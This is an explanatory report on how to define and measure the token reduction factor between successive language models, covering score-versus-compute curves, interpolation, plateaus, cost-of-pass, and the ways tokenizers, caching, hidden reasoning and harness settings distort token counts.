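# How many fewer tokens a new AI model needs to match its predecessor's score

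## Why a model's score depends on how many tokens it uses

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. Processing each token takes computation, so the number of tokens a model processes during a task roughly measures the computation used for it. Researchers call this computation inference compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model.

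People usually compare a new model with its predecessor by score. For example, the new model might get 70% on a test where the old one got 60%. They can also compare how many tokens each model needs to reach 60%. If the old model needs 8 million and the new one needs 2 million, the new model reaches the same score with a quarter of the tokens. This comparison makes sense only because a model's score varies with the number of tokens the tester lets it use.

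### What counts as a token

Input tokens are the text the model reads, such as the question, attached documents and the results its tools return. Output tokens are the text it writes. Many recent models also write reasoning tokens, in which they work through a problem before and between the parts of the visible answer. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, customers cannot see these tokens through its programming interface, but the tokens still take up room in the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), and OpenAI bills them as output. A problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Cached tokens are input that the provider has already processed in an earlier request, and they are cheap to read again.

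Tokens differ in price depending on their kind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Astra's prices per million tokens as $8 for fresh input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. A request with 10,000 tokens of fresh input, 5,000 of reasoning and a 500-token answer would use 15,500 tokens and cost 30 cents, including 20 cents for reasoning that the customer never sees. Counting only the visible answer would give a total of 500 tokens. A claim about "tokens used" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kinds were counted.

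Users can influence how much a model reasons through an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high and max. *Effort*, Anthropic's guide to the setting on its Claude models, describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". On a hard enough problem, Claude still reasons at the low setting, but less than it would at a high one. Anthropic also warns that a given level does not produce the same amount of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5, so two models set to "high" may do quite different amounts of reasoning.

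A token budget is stricter. It is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one attempt, and the attempt ends there even if the model has not finished. Under OpenAI's output cap, a model can use every token on reasoning and return no visible answer, and the customer still pays.

Budgets matter most for agents, which are models that repeatedly run a command, read the result and choose the next command. The software around the model, called the harness, provides the tools, manages the context and decides when a run ends. The model typically rereads the conversation so far at each step, so input tokens accumulate and long runs commonly total millions of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt in their main experiments, counting input, output and reasoning together. No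 model in their study could fit that many tokens in its context window, so the harness replaced the earlier part of the conversation with a summary written by the model whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens.

### From one score to a curve

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. For a programming task, the rule may be that the code passes automatic tests, and for a medical conversation, it may be a rubric that physicians designed. The score is usually the average mark over all the tasks, often with several attempts at each.

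For some years, one number described a model's performance on a benchmark well enough. Testers could raise a score by using more computation, but only up to a point. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, reports that Google's Minerva model went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a mathematics benchmark when researchers had it write many solutions and took the most common answer. The gains from this method level off before 100 solutions. Agents also stopped benefiting from extra computation early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with the security company Irregular in March 2026. It reports that many older models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost of a test without improving the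 result.

Reasoning models changed this. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy in a mathematics competition rose steadily as it used more test-time compute. According to Brown's slides, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and a later OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and harnesses now keep the company's models working for days or weeks.

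A model's token budget can determine whether it completes a task at all. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that AISI uses as a test, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, and could not have distinguished a model that lacked the skill from one that ran out of tokens. Money was hardly an obstacle to a larger budget. In the March study, which used other cyber tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive.

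A score curve avoids this problem by showing the score at every token budget, with tokens on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. McFadyen and colleagues build their curves from individual attempts. On a pass-or-fail task, an attempt counts as zero until the token at which the model first submits a correct solution, and as one from then on. The height of the curve at 5 million tokens is therefore the share of attempts that succeeded within 5 million tokens. A long exercise such as The Last Ones can instead be scored by steps completed, in which case the curve shows the average proportion of its 32 steps that the model completed.

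Most score curves rise quickly and then flatten into a plateau, where further tokens add almost nothing. If testing stops while the curve is still rising, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out in its discussion of the o1 chart that readers have to allow for this. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score takes a multiple of the tokens the last one took. AISI found roughly this pattern in its cyber tasks, where every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. It gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so gaining another five points would require a budget of nearly 100 million tokens.

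### Brown's argument for plotting the curve

Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who wrote the Stanford slides, argued for reporting curves in several talks in 2026, including an invited one, *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in April. In the abstract for a talk at another conference, ICML, titled *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he writes that "single-number benchmarks obscure both capability and safety-relevant trends" and proposes plotting performance against compute instead. He writes on the slides that "Score vs Compute/Time is the right way to eval", and he uses dollars as the measure when he discusses safety. The choice between tokens, cost and time matters less to his argument than plotting the score against one of them.

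Brown observes that longer reasoning, better harnesses and teams of agents all raise scores as spending rises, so a single score reflects the tester's spending as well as the model. This becomes dangerous in safety tests. Brown says evaluators who want to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon typically spend less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. A reassuring result on the smaller budget does not show what the model could do with the larger one, so he wants evaluators to plot scores against spending and project the curve towards the larger budget. He admits that this gets hard for very long runs, because the only sure way to learn how a model behaves after a month of work is to run it for a month.

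*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, plots benchmark results against the number of tokens used and finds that the gain per additional token shrinks until performance levels off. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues ran on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added about 0.3 points. A single score is fine for a benchmark like that. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. These results limit Brown's claim but don't refute it, since a tester still has to plot score against tokens at least once to find out whether a single score is enough for a given benchmark.

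### Two ways to compare two models

In a note on metrics of ability, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes two ways to compare two models' curves on one chart. The vertical gap is the difference in score when both models use the same amount of tokens, money or time. The horizontal gap is the difference in how much each model needs to reach the same score, usually one that the older model reached. In the example at the start, the older model needs 8 million tokens and the newer model needs 2 million. The token reduction factor is the older model's tokens divided by the newer model's, which here is 4.

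If each new generation (one release in a developer's series at the same size or price level, as from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6) did the same work with proportionally fewer tokens, its curve would be the old curve shifted left. The factor would then be the same at every target score, and METR notes that this one measure of efficiency would be enough to describe the improvement. METR sees some reason to doubt that models improve this way, since new ones seem to gain most at high expenditure, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached however much was spent. The horizontal gap is undefined at such scores, because an older model that plateaus at 40% can't reach 60% with any number of tokens.

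A model can also improve in reach or reliability while using the same number of tokens per solved task. Its reach is the share of tasks it can solve at all within the tested budget, and its reliability is how often it solves a task within its reach over repeated attempts.

Forecasters still care about the horizontal gap because it affects how soon an expensive ability becomes cheap. Brown calls large-scale test-time compute a window into the future because what costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. He does not derive that figure. A 10,000-fold fall in one year would be extraordinary, and cheaper tokens would presumably have to account for part of it. But he is right about the direction, because the faster the token requirement falls, the sooner general use follows a first demonstration that only a rich laboratory can afford.

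Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two sources of progress by comparing the cost of running a model with what a human would charge for the same job. If a new model does better only because its operator now spends nearly as much on it as a human would cost, the gain can't be repeated in the same way without paying more than the human. If the model does better at the same fraction of the human cost, the budget doesn't prevent the next model from repeating the gain. Comparing how many tokens the models need to reach the same score is one way to tell these cases apart, as long as the price of a token has not changed much.

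Forecasts of how many tokens future models will need depend heavily on how large the reductions are and how regularly they come. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, the reported reduction was 4.9-fold. Three such steps in a row would bring the token requirement below a hundredth of its starting level. OpenAI reported a smaller reduction in November. On GDPval v2, its internal test of long professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra with 22% fewer output tokens. Three steps of that size would cut output tokens by only about half. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different companies and different tasks, and OpenAI's does not hold the score equal. Still, they show that forecasts can differ widely depending on whether the Mythos Preview figure is part of a trend or an anomaly.

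## How the token reduction is defined and calculated

Write s(x) for a model's score curve. Read the other way, the curve gives the fewest tokens with which the model reaches a chosen target score S. Mathematicians call this the inverse of s. In its July 2026 note on metrics of ability, METR calls it "expenditure at fixed score", where the expenditure can be tokens, money or time. If x_old(S) and x_new(S) are the fewest tokens with which the older and the newer model reach S, the token reduction factor is

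R(S) = x_old(S) / x_new(S)

The factor can differ between target scores, so a claim that a model needs a quarter of the tokens is incomplete without the target score. The definition uses the fewest tokens that reach S because a model's score sometimes falls as it uses more tokens. For example, if a model reaches 60% at medium effort, drops to 59% at high effort and rises again at max effort, x(60%) is its token count at medium effort. If a model never reaches S, x(S) has no finite value.

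METR's note defines this ratio for a human and a model, dividing what the human needs to reach a score by what the model needs. R(S) is the same ratio with the older model in place of the human.

### Percentages and factors

Developers usually announce the reduction as a percentage. A model that uses a fraction p fewer tokens uses 1 − p of the old amount, so the reduction factor is R = 1 / (1 − p). According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*, Anthropic said that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, with 76% fewer output tokens. That leaves 24% of the tokens, so R is 1 / 0.24, or about 4.2. Conversely, the 4.9-fold reduction reported for Claude Mythos Preview is a cut of about 80%.

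Large percentage reductions are hard to compare by eye. An 80% cut is a reduction by a factor of 5, a 90% cut by a factor of 10, and a 95% cut by a factor of 20. Rounding to the nearest whole percent hardly matters at 50%, but "95% fewer" could mean any factor between about 18 and 22.

Anthropic also said that at high effort Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 points with 48% fewer tokens. The formula gives 1.9 here, which is only a lower bound on the token reduction factor at Sonnet 4.5's score, because Opus 4.5 needs no more tokens to match that score than to beat it. The medium-effort figure of 4.2 is consistent with this bound. OpenAI's 22% reduction in tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra also came with a higher score, so it likewise implies a factor of at least 1.3 at GPT-6 Astra's score.

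Research papers often report such bounds as if they were exact. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for training small models to reason more briefly. The base model scored 40.7% with 5,890 tokens, and the trained version scored 42.3% with 2,023. The paper reports this as a 2.9-fold compression, but the factor would probably be a little higher if the trained version only had to match the base model's 40.7%.

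### Fixed targets in optimisation

Researchers who test optimisation algorithms, which search for good solutions to problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities, have long faced the same choice of what to hold fixed. They commonly measure an algorithm's effort by counting the candidate solutions it evaluates, because this count, like a token count, does not depend on the machine's speed. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) calls the vertical comparison fixed-budget and the horizontal comparison fixed-target.

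The origin of the fixed-target idea is hard to identify, according to *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020), because asking how long an algorithm takes to reach a good enough solution is a small step from asking how long it takes to reach the best one. The earliest explicit definition it identifies in the theoretical literature on running times is from a 2013 paper mainly about fixed budgets.

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue for the fixed-target approach in *COCO*, a description of how their benchmarking platform measures performance. "Seven times faster" means the same thing on every problem, while the meaning of "half the error" depends on how much harder it is to halve the error, which nobody knows in advance. Differences in benchmark scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point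 out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although each is a gain of five points. They therefore fixed the score and found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. The token reduction factor applies the same idea to the computation a model uses after training.

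### Measuring the factor

A tester first has to choose the target, and the choice can greatly change the result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the price of reaching various milestones on six benchmarks had fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The usual target for a new model is its predecessor's published score. Hansen and colleagues sometimes choose a budget first and use what a reference algorithm achieves with it as the target. A tester could do the same with the budget that people normally give the older model, which would make it harder to pick a flattering target.

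Calculating the factor at several targets is safer still. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) does this with cost, tracing the cheapest model to reach each score from 5% to 55%, in steps of 5%, on a programming benchmark called WeirdML. The post cautions that the steps are hardly independent, since they come from the same models. Ten similar factors are therefore much weaker evidence if they come from one pair of models than if they come from ten pairs.

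The next step is to measure both models on the same tasks at several budgets, with the same harness and the same rule for counting tokens. McFadyen and colleagues take the whole curve from one set of long attempts, but a tester can instead do separate runs at different budgets or effort settings. METR warns that the two methods agree only if a run does not depend on what the model expects to happen later. A model that knows its budget might work differently when the budget changes, as a person does when given a week rather than a day to finish a job.

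Hernandez and Brown ran into a version of this problem in training. Their schedule cut the learning rate tenfold after 30 passes through the data, and many of their networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold while barely changing the final accuracy. Similarly, a long run designed to reach the highest score may take longer than necessary to reach a modest score.

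The horizontal axis also has to measure tokens the same way for both models. A limit of 1 million tokens on each task is different from an average of 1 million per task, because an average lets the model use more than 1 million on hard tasks if it uses fewer on easy ones.

When two published results have nearly equal scores, a tester can compare their token counts directly, without using the curves. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million, a factor of about 8.6. But GPT-5.2 is a larger model as well as a later one, so this isn't a reduction from one generation to the next.

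Usually no measured point lands exactly on the target, and the tester has to interpolate between the points on either side. If a model scores s₁ with x₁ tokens and s₂ with x₂, a straight line on a logarithmic token axis gives

log x(S) = log x₁ + (S − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁) × (log x₂ − log x₁)

If the target score is halfway between the scores reached at 100,000 and 1 million tokens, interpolating on a logarithmic token axis gives about 316,000 tokens. Interpolating on an ordinary axis would give 550,000. The logarithmic method suits curves like those AISI found in its cyber tasks, which were roughly straight on a logarithmic axis.

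Video engineers have had a standard procedure for this kind of calculation since 2001. They use it to find how many fewer bits a new codec (a method of compressing video) needs for the same picture quality. Herglotz, Och and colleagues describe the procedure in *The Bjøntegaard Bible* (2023). Engineers measure each codec at a few settings, often four, and take the logarithm of the bitrate. They then draw a smooth curve through each codec's points and average the gap between the two curves over the range of quality that both codecs reach. *Preserve to Compress* (2026), a paper on image compression, points out that averaging logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean of the ratios. Herglotz and colleagues found that the interpolation caused average errors below half a percentage point in standard use. The errors reached 5 percentage points in less usual comparisons, though measuring at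 more settings could halve them.

If the older model never reaches the target score, the tester can calculate only a minimum for the reduction factor. Suppose the older model falls short at 1 million tokens, the largest budget tested, while the newer model needs 200,000. The factor is then more than 5, and finding the exact figure would require running the older model for longer. Recording 1 million as the number of tokens the older model needed would understate the reduction. Hernandez and Brown describe a similar problem in a benchmark of mathematical solvers, which recorded 30,000 seconds whenever a solver had not found the best solution by then. They expect that older, weaker solvers hit this limit more often, which would have made them look better than they were and the measured progress smaller. Some optimisation researchers instead record ten times the limit for every failed run, but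 then the average depends heavily on the penalty they chose. Reporting the factor as "more than 5" avoids both the understatement and the dependence on a chosen penalty.

The tester should also put an interval around the ratio, because a different sample of tasks would have produced different curves. To do this, the tester draws tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original. The tester then rebuilds both curves from the runs on those tasks, recalculates the ratio, and repeats these steps about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Both models should get the same draw each time, since a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If the older model misses the target in some draws, those draws count as larger than any finite ratio, because leaving them out would make the interval too low and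 too narrow.

Hansen and colleagues use a closely related procedure, but they resample runs to simulate an algorithm that restarts after each failure. They warn that when there are few successes, a large difference can be due to chance. For instance, four successes in 15 runs is not significantly different from none in 15.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs an old model and a new model on the same benchmark and finds that they need the following numbers of tokens.

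| Target score | Old model | New model | Token reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 100,000 | 3 |
| 60% | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 5 |
| 70% | never reached | 500,000 | does not exist |

The vertical comparison at 300,000 tokens requires interpolating the new model's score. The old model scores 50% at that point. The new model scores 60% at 200,000 tokens and 70% at 500,000, so interpolating on a logarithmic axis gives it about 64% at 300,000, a lead of about 14 points. The developer could truthfully advertise that the new model needs half, a third or a fifth as many tokens, or that it scores 14 points higher.

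The video engineers' average gives a factor of about 3.1 over the scores that both models reach, from 40% to 60%. It is a fair summary of that range, but it doesn't show that the factor rises from 2 to 5, and it excludes the 70% score. Herglotz and colleagues recommend plotting the relative difference along the whole curve for similar reasons.

### The plateau problem

Suppose the tester now gives the old model 10 million tokens and it reaches 62%. The new model needs about 240,000 tokens to reach the same score, estimated by interpolation. Moving the target from 60% to 62% raises the factor from 5 to about 42.

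The new model has not changed, and the number of tokens it needs rose by only a fifth. Nearly all of the increase comes from the old model's curve, which is now so flat that gaining two more points takes ten times the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues would still not call this growth weak, because they reserve that term for curves that rise by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling, and the old model still gains 2.

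Sampling error and small choices of method also matter more on a plateau. At a target of 61%, logarithmic interpolation gives a factor of about 14 and ordinary interpolation about 24. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. With the new model kept at 200,000 tokens, the factor is 2.7 if the old model's true curve lies 5 points higher than measured, because the old model then needs about 550,000 tokens to reach 60%. If the true curve lies 5 points lower, the old model doesn't reach 60% even with 10 million tokens, and the factor is more than 50. A reported factor of 5 is therefore compatible with almost any true factor above 2.7, and errors larger than one standard error would widen the range further.

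Hernandez and Brown's result has a milder form of the same problem. Their AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes through the training data and took another 28 to gain the last 0.3 points. They calculate that if the original researchers had stopped training at 62 passes, the 44-fold improvement would have been 30-fold. They found no simple remedy and reported the problem as a limitation.

For language models, the risk of an inflated factor is greatest when a developer uses the predecessor's best score at its highest effort setting as the target. This is the most natural target for an announcement, but it may lie on the flattest part of the older model's curve. Calculating a second factor at a target a few points lower would show whether the plateau had inflated the first. If the factor falls from 42 to 5, for example, most of the headline figure came from the plateau.

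### When one factor is enough

One number describes the whole difference between two models only if the new curve is the old one shifted left. In symbols, this means that at every budget x

s_new(x) = s_old(kx)

Here k is the token reduction factor at every target score, and log k is the size of the shift on a logarithmic token axis. The two curves have the same slope at any given score and level off at the same score.

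The invented models fail this test. Between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, the old model gains about 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The new one gains 25 to 33 over its range, so the gap between the curves widens as the score rises, and the factor grows with it. The new model also reaches 70%, which the old one never does, and shifting the old curve to the left could not produce that. Redwood Research expects new real models both to move the curve somewhat to the left and to keep gaining points for longer before returns level off. Only the move to the left would show up as a constant factor.

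Factors from successive generations can also be multiplied if the curves only shift. Otherwise, the factors need to share a target score. If model B needs a third of model A's tokens to reach 50%, and model C needs half of B's to reach 50%, then C needs a sixth of A's, because B's token count cancels out. But if the second comparison uses B's own, higher score as its target, B's token count differs between the two comparisons and doesn't cancel. Multiplying the factors that developers announce for each new release may therefore give a total that wouldn't match any direct test of the first model against the last.

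When one curve is not just a shifted copy of the other, a tester can measure efficiency task by task. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of its five attempts, and they compare output tokens only on those tasks. They measure reach and reliability separately. A newer model can have harder tasks within its reach, which may take more tokens and hide a real saving, so the researchers repeat the comparison on the tasks that every model can solve.

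### Other ways to summarise a curve

METR's note describes ten metrics, five of which use only the models' own curves. These five are the score at a fixed expenditure, the expenditure at a fixed score, the score at a practical plateau, the slope, and an expenditure-adjusted score. A model whose curve keeps rising has no plateau score. The slope can be given in points per tenfold increase in spending or as the percentage gain in score for each 1% of extra spending. The expenditure-adjusted score is the score that, received for free, would be as valuable as using the model at its best budget. Calculating it requires someone to decide how much a point is worth.

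The other five metrics compare a model with people. For METR's time horizon, testers record whether a model with a fixed budget matches a human reference score on each task, and estimate how long people take on the tasks where it succeeds half the time. A continuous version measures how long a person would need to reach the model's exact score. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the model does at least as well as a person with the same budget. The last two metrics are the largest saving from using the model instead of a person, and the ratio of human to model cost at a fixed score. METR generally avoids recommending one metric over another in the note.

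### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a measure that needs no target score. They divide the cost of one attempt at a problem by the chance that the attempt succeeds:

v = C / R

Here R is the success rate, not the reduction factor. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds one time in four, a correct answer takes four attempts on average and so costs 40 cents. Counting tokens instead of money gives the average number of tokens per correct answer. Optimisation researchers use almost the same formula. Hansen and colleagues calculate average running time by dividing the total effort over all runs, including failures, by the number of successes.

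Cost-of-pass falls when a model succeeds more often as well as when it uses fewer tokens. A new model that uses as many tokens per attempt as its predecessor but succeeds 80% of the time instead of 40% has half the cost-of-pass. The measure is a tempting shortcut because it needs only one setting per model. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) uses the inverse, accuracy divided by average tokens, as a rough figure for token efficiency.

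Tokens per correct answer can be a badly misleading shortcut for the token reduction factor. If every attempt in the invented example uses its full budget, the old model takes 250,000 tokens per correct answer at its smallest budget and about 1.7 million at its largest, so the same model looks almost seven times less efficient at the larger budget. The new model takes about 714,000 at its largest budget. Comparing that with the old model at its smallest budget would suggest that the new model needs nearly three times as many tokens, although it needs fewer at every score both can reach.

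A more basic problem is the assumption that retrying helps. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 50%, but only the first can solve more tasks by retrying. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by defining cost-of-pass separately for each problem, with an infinite cost for any problem the model never solves. One such problem would make the average infinite, so they use a human expert wherever the expert is cheaper. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average cost was $14.01 using GPT-4o or an expert, and $2.03 using o3-mini or an expert.

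The token count also depends on how long failed attempts run. An agent that gives up early on a hopeless attempt uses fewer tokens than one that continues until it reaches the tester's limit. Hansen and colleagues warn that when the tester sets the limit and the model succeeds less than half the time, simulated restarts are likely to make an algorithm look worse than it is near that limit and beyond. An average also doesn't show how much token use varies between attempts. A model that usually finishes in 50,000 tokens but occasionally takes 5 million may have the same average as one that always takes 500,000. Hoos and Stützle, in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (1998), argue that comparing algorithms with random running times by their averages is imprecise at best and can lead to wrong conclusions. They plot the whole distribution of running times instead.

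## What can distort a token count

A token reduction factor means little unless both models' token counts measure the same thing. A developer may change how text splits into tokens, a usage record may leave out part of a run, or the two models may run under different rules. Some of these differences exaggerate the newer model's reduction, while others hide a real one. Several change the count by as much as the reductions developers announce.

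### Tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, so two models with different tokenizers get different token counts from the same text. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, has a new tokenizer. Anthropic estimated that the same input would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as on Opus 4.6, depending on the content.

Independent counts were mostly near the top of that range or above it. *Opus 4.7 tokenizer hikes tokens 1.46x, costs 40% more* gives 7,335 tokens for Opus 4.7's system prompt (its standing instructions), against 5,039 with the old tokenizer, a ratio of 1.46. The ratio for a PDF was only 1.08. According to AI Beat (2026), the website Claude Code Camp measured ratios of 1.47 for technical documentation, 1.29 to 1.45 for code and about 1.20 for English prose. daily.dev adds a ratio of 1.01 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean text.

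The largest sample comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. *Claude Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer Made Your Bill 12–27% Bigger* reports 32–45% more tokens across more than a million of these requests. Summerville notes in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* that people use Opus on OpenRouter mainly for programming, so the figure fits the ratios for code. A ratio of 1.3 to 1.45 is therefore a reasonable guess for a coding agent, while the change is negligible for Japanese documents.

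If the newer model has the tokenizer that produces more tokens, the measured factor comes out too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model needs 1,000,000 tokens to reach the target score, and a new model gets there by reading and writing half as much text. With the old tokenizer, the new model would use 500,000 tokens. Its own tokenizer produces 30% more, so it uses 650,000, and the tester measures

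1,000,000 / 650,000 ≈ 1.5

although the true saving in text is 2-fold. Multiplying the measured factor by the tokenizer ratio, 1.3, recovers the 2. The correction is only as good as the ratio, though. With the ratio for English prose the answer would be about 1.8, and with the ratio for technical documentation about 2.3. A small saving can vanish altogether: a true factor of 1.2 would come out as 0.92, and the new model would look wasteful despite handling a sixth less text.

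Recounting both models' text with one tokenizer is safer. Anthropic offers a free token-counting service that can do this for Claude models (Willison, 2026). If the developer doesn't return a model's reasoning text, the tester can't recount it and has to estimate the ratio between the tokenizers' counts from the visible text.

The raw token count is the right measure of computation, since the model has to process every extra token a new tokenizer produces, but comparing how much text two models read and write requires correcting for the tokenizer. On an internal coding test, Anthropic reported better token usage for Opus 4.7 than for Opus 4.6 at every effort level. Opus 4.7's tokenizer produces more tokens from the same text, so if Anthropic counted each model's tokens with that model's own tokenizer, the saving in text was larger than its chart shows.

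### Input, output and cached tokens

McFadyen and colleagues plot their score curves against total tokens but measure efficiency in output tokens. The two counts can give very different efficiency factors for an agent because it rereads the conversation at each step, so its total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose an agent works for 40 steps, and at each step it writes 500 tokens and its tools return 1,500. The conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per step and the agent rereads it each time, so it writes 20,000 tokens but reads about 1.56 million. If a newer model finishes in 20 such steps, it writes half as many tokens, but its total, read and written, falls by a factor of about 4, from 1.58 million to 390,000. If the newer model instead takes 40 steps but writes only 250 tokens at each, its output again halves, but its total falls by a factor of only 1.15,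 because tool results make up most of what it rereads. A tester should report both the output factor and the total factor, since the gap between them helps show whether the model took fewer steps or wrote less at each one.

Most of this rereading comes from the provider's cache. Anthropic's guide to tracking costs in its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, lists cache reads and cache writes separately from other input. A tester who adds up only the input and output fields therefore misses most of what the agent read, which moves the factor closer to the factor for output alone.

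Counting only uncached input makes the count depend on timing. Cache entries last five minutes by default for customers who use an API key. If a slow tool delays a run by six minutes, the model must process the whole conversation again, and it looks less efficient even though its input is no larger. Counting all input, whether cached or not, removes this effect.

### Hidden reasoning and sub-agents

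Counting only the visible text usually makes a newer model look more efficient than it is, because developers have been hiding more of what their models write. Claude Opus 5 returned the short notes it wrote between tool calls as ordinary text. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the newer model's notes arrive in its reasoning blocks, which are empty by default. A tester who counted the returned text would count fewer tokens for Opus 5.5 even if both models wrote the same amount.

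The remedy is to use the provider's count of output tokens, which includes hidden reasoning, but this count can also be misread. In the Agent SDK, the output count attached to each message is a placeholder recorded before the model writes its response, and the real number appears only in the final result. The SDK also issues several messages with the same identifier and usage figures when a model calls several tools at once. Anthropic tells developers to count each identifier once. Otherwise, a model that makes more parallel calls would seem to read more tokens than it does.

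Sub-agents, which are additional model runs that the main agent gives part of the job, can distort the factor much further. The SDK's usage field covers only the main agent, while its modelUsage field covers the sub-agents too. Suppose an old model does a task alone with 1 million tokens, and a new one uses 250,000 itself and 600,000 through sub-agents. The usage field would give a factor of 4, but the true factor is about 1.2. Sub-agents may also run on a smaller model, whose tokens take less computation, so the tester should list each model's tokens separately before adding them.

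Token counts can also leave out tokens used in failed runs. If the agent software crashes, its final record may show zero tokens. If a run exceeds its spending limit, the usage field omits the response that pushed it over. Both gaps make whichever model fails more often look more efficient than it is.

### Effort labels and defaults

Other Claude models besides Sonnet 5 and 5.5 also have effort labels that stand for different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 thinks more than Opus 4.6 at higher effort levels, particularly late in an agent's run. But Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* reports that at low and medium effort, Opus 4.7 beats Opus 4.6 at the same level, sometimes with fewer tokens. The same two models could therefore give a factor above 1 at medium effort and below 1 at high. Opus 5.5 also tends to think more per turn than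 Opus 5 at the same label, most of all at the top two levels, so comparing them label by label tends to understate the newer model's efficiency.

A change in the default effort level can raise or lower the factor. Opus 5 runs at high effort by default, and Opus 5.5 at medium. A tester who leaves the setting alone would credit the new model with using fewer tokens, though the old one might have used as few at medium. Anthropic did the opposite in Claude Code, its programming agent, when it raised the default for Opus 4.7 to xhigh, a new level between high and max. It set the default for Opus 4.8 to high.

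Comparing score curves measured at every effort level avoids both problems. The report should also give any numerical limit on reasoning, because effort labels can be ambiguous. McFadyen and colleagues label their Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 runs "xhigh", a level that Anthropic lists only for Opus 4.7 and later. Their limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call is easier to interpret.

### Compaction and stopping rules

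Compaction replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. This stops the text that the agent rereads from growing without limit, so over a very long run the total token count grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of with its square. If only the newer model has compaction, its total may fall because of the software rather than the model. This could easily happen by accident, since Anthropic's *Compaction* lists Opus 4.6 and 4.7 among the supported models but not Opus 4.5. Compaction can also raise the total if a poor summary drops something the model needs and it has to repeat work.

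Giving both models the same harness and compaction threshold removes most of the problem. But if the newer model's tokenizer produces 30% more tokens, a threshold of 130,000 tokens holds only as much text as 100,000 did before, so that model compacts sooner. Summarising also uses tokens, and AWS's *Compaction* warns that the main input and output counts leave these out, so customers have to add up a separate list to get the full total. The omission can be substantial, because summarising a 130,000-token conversation means reading it once more.

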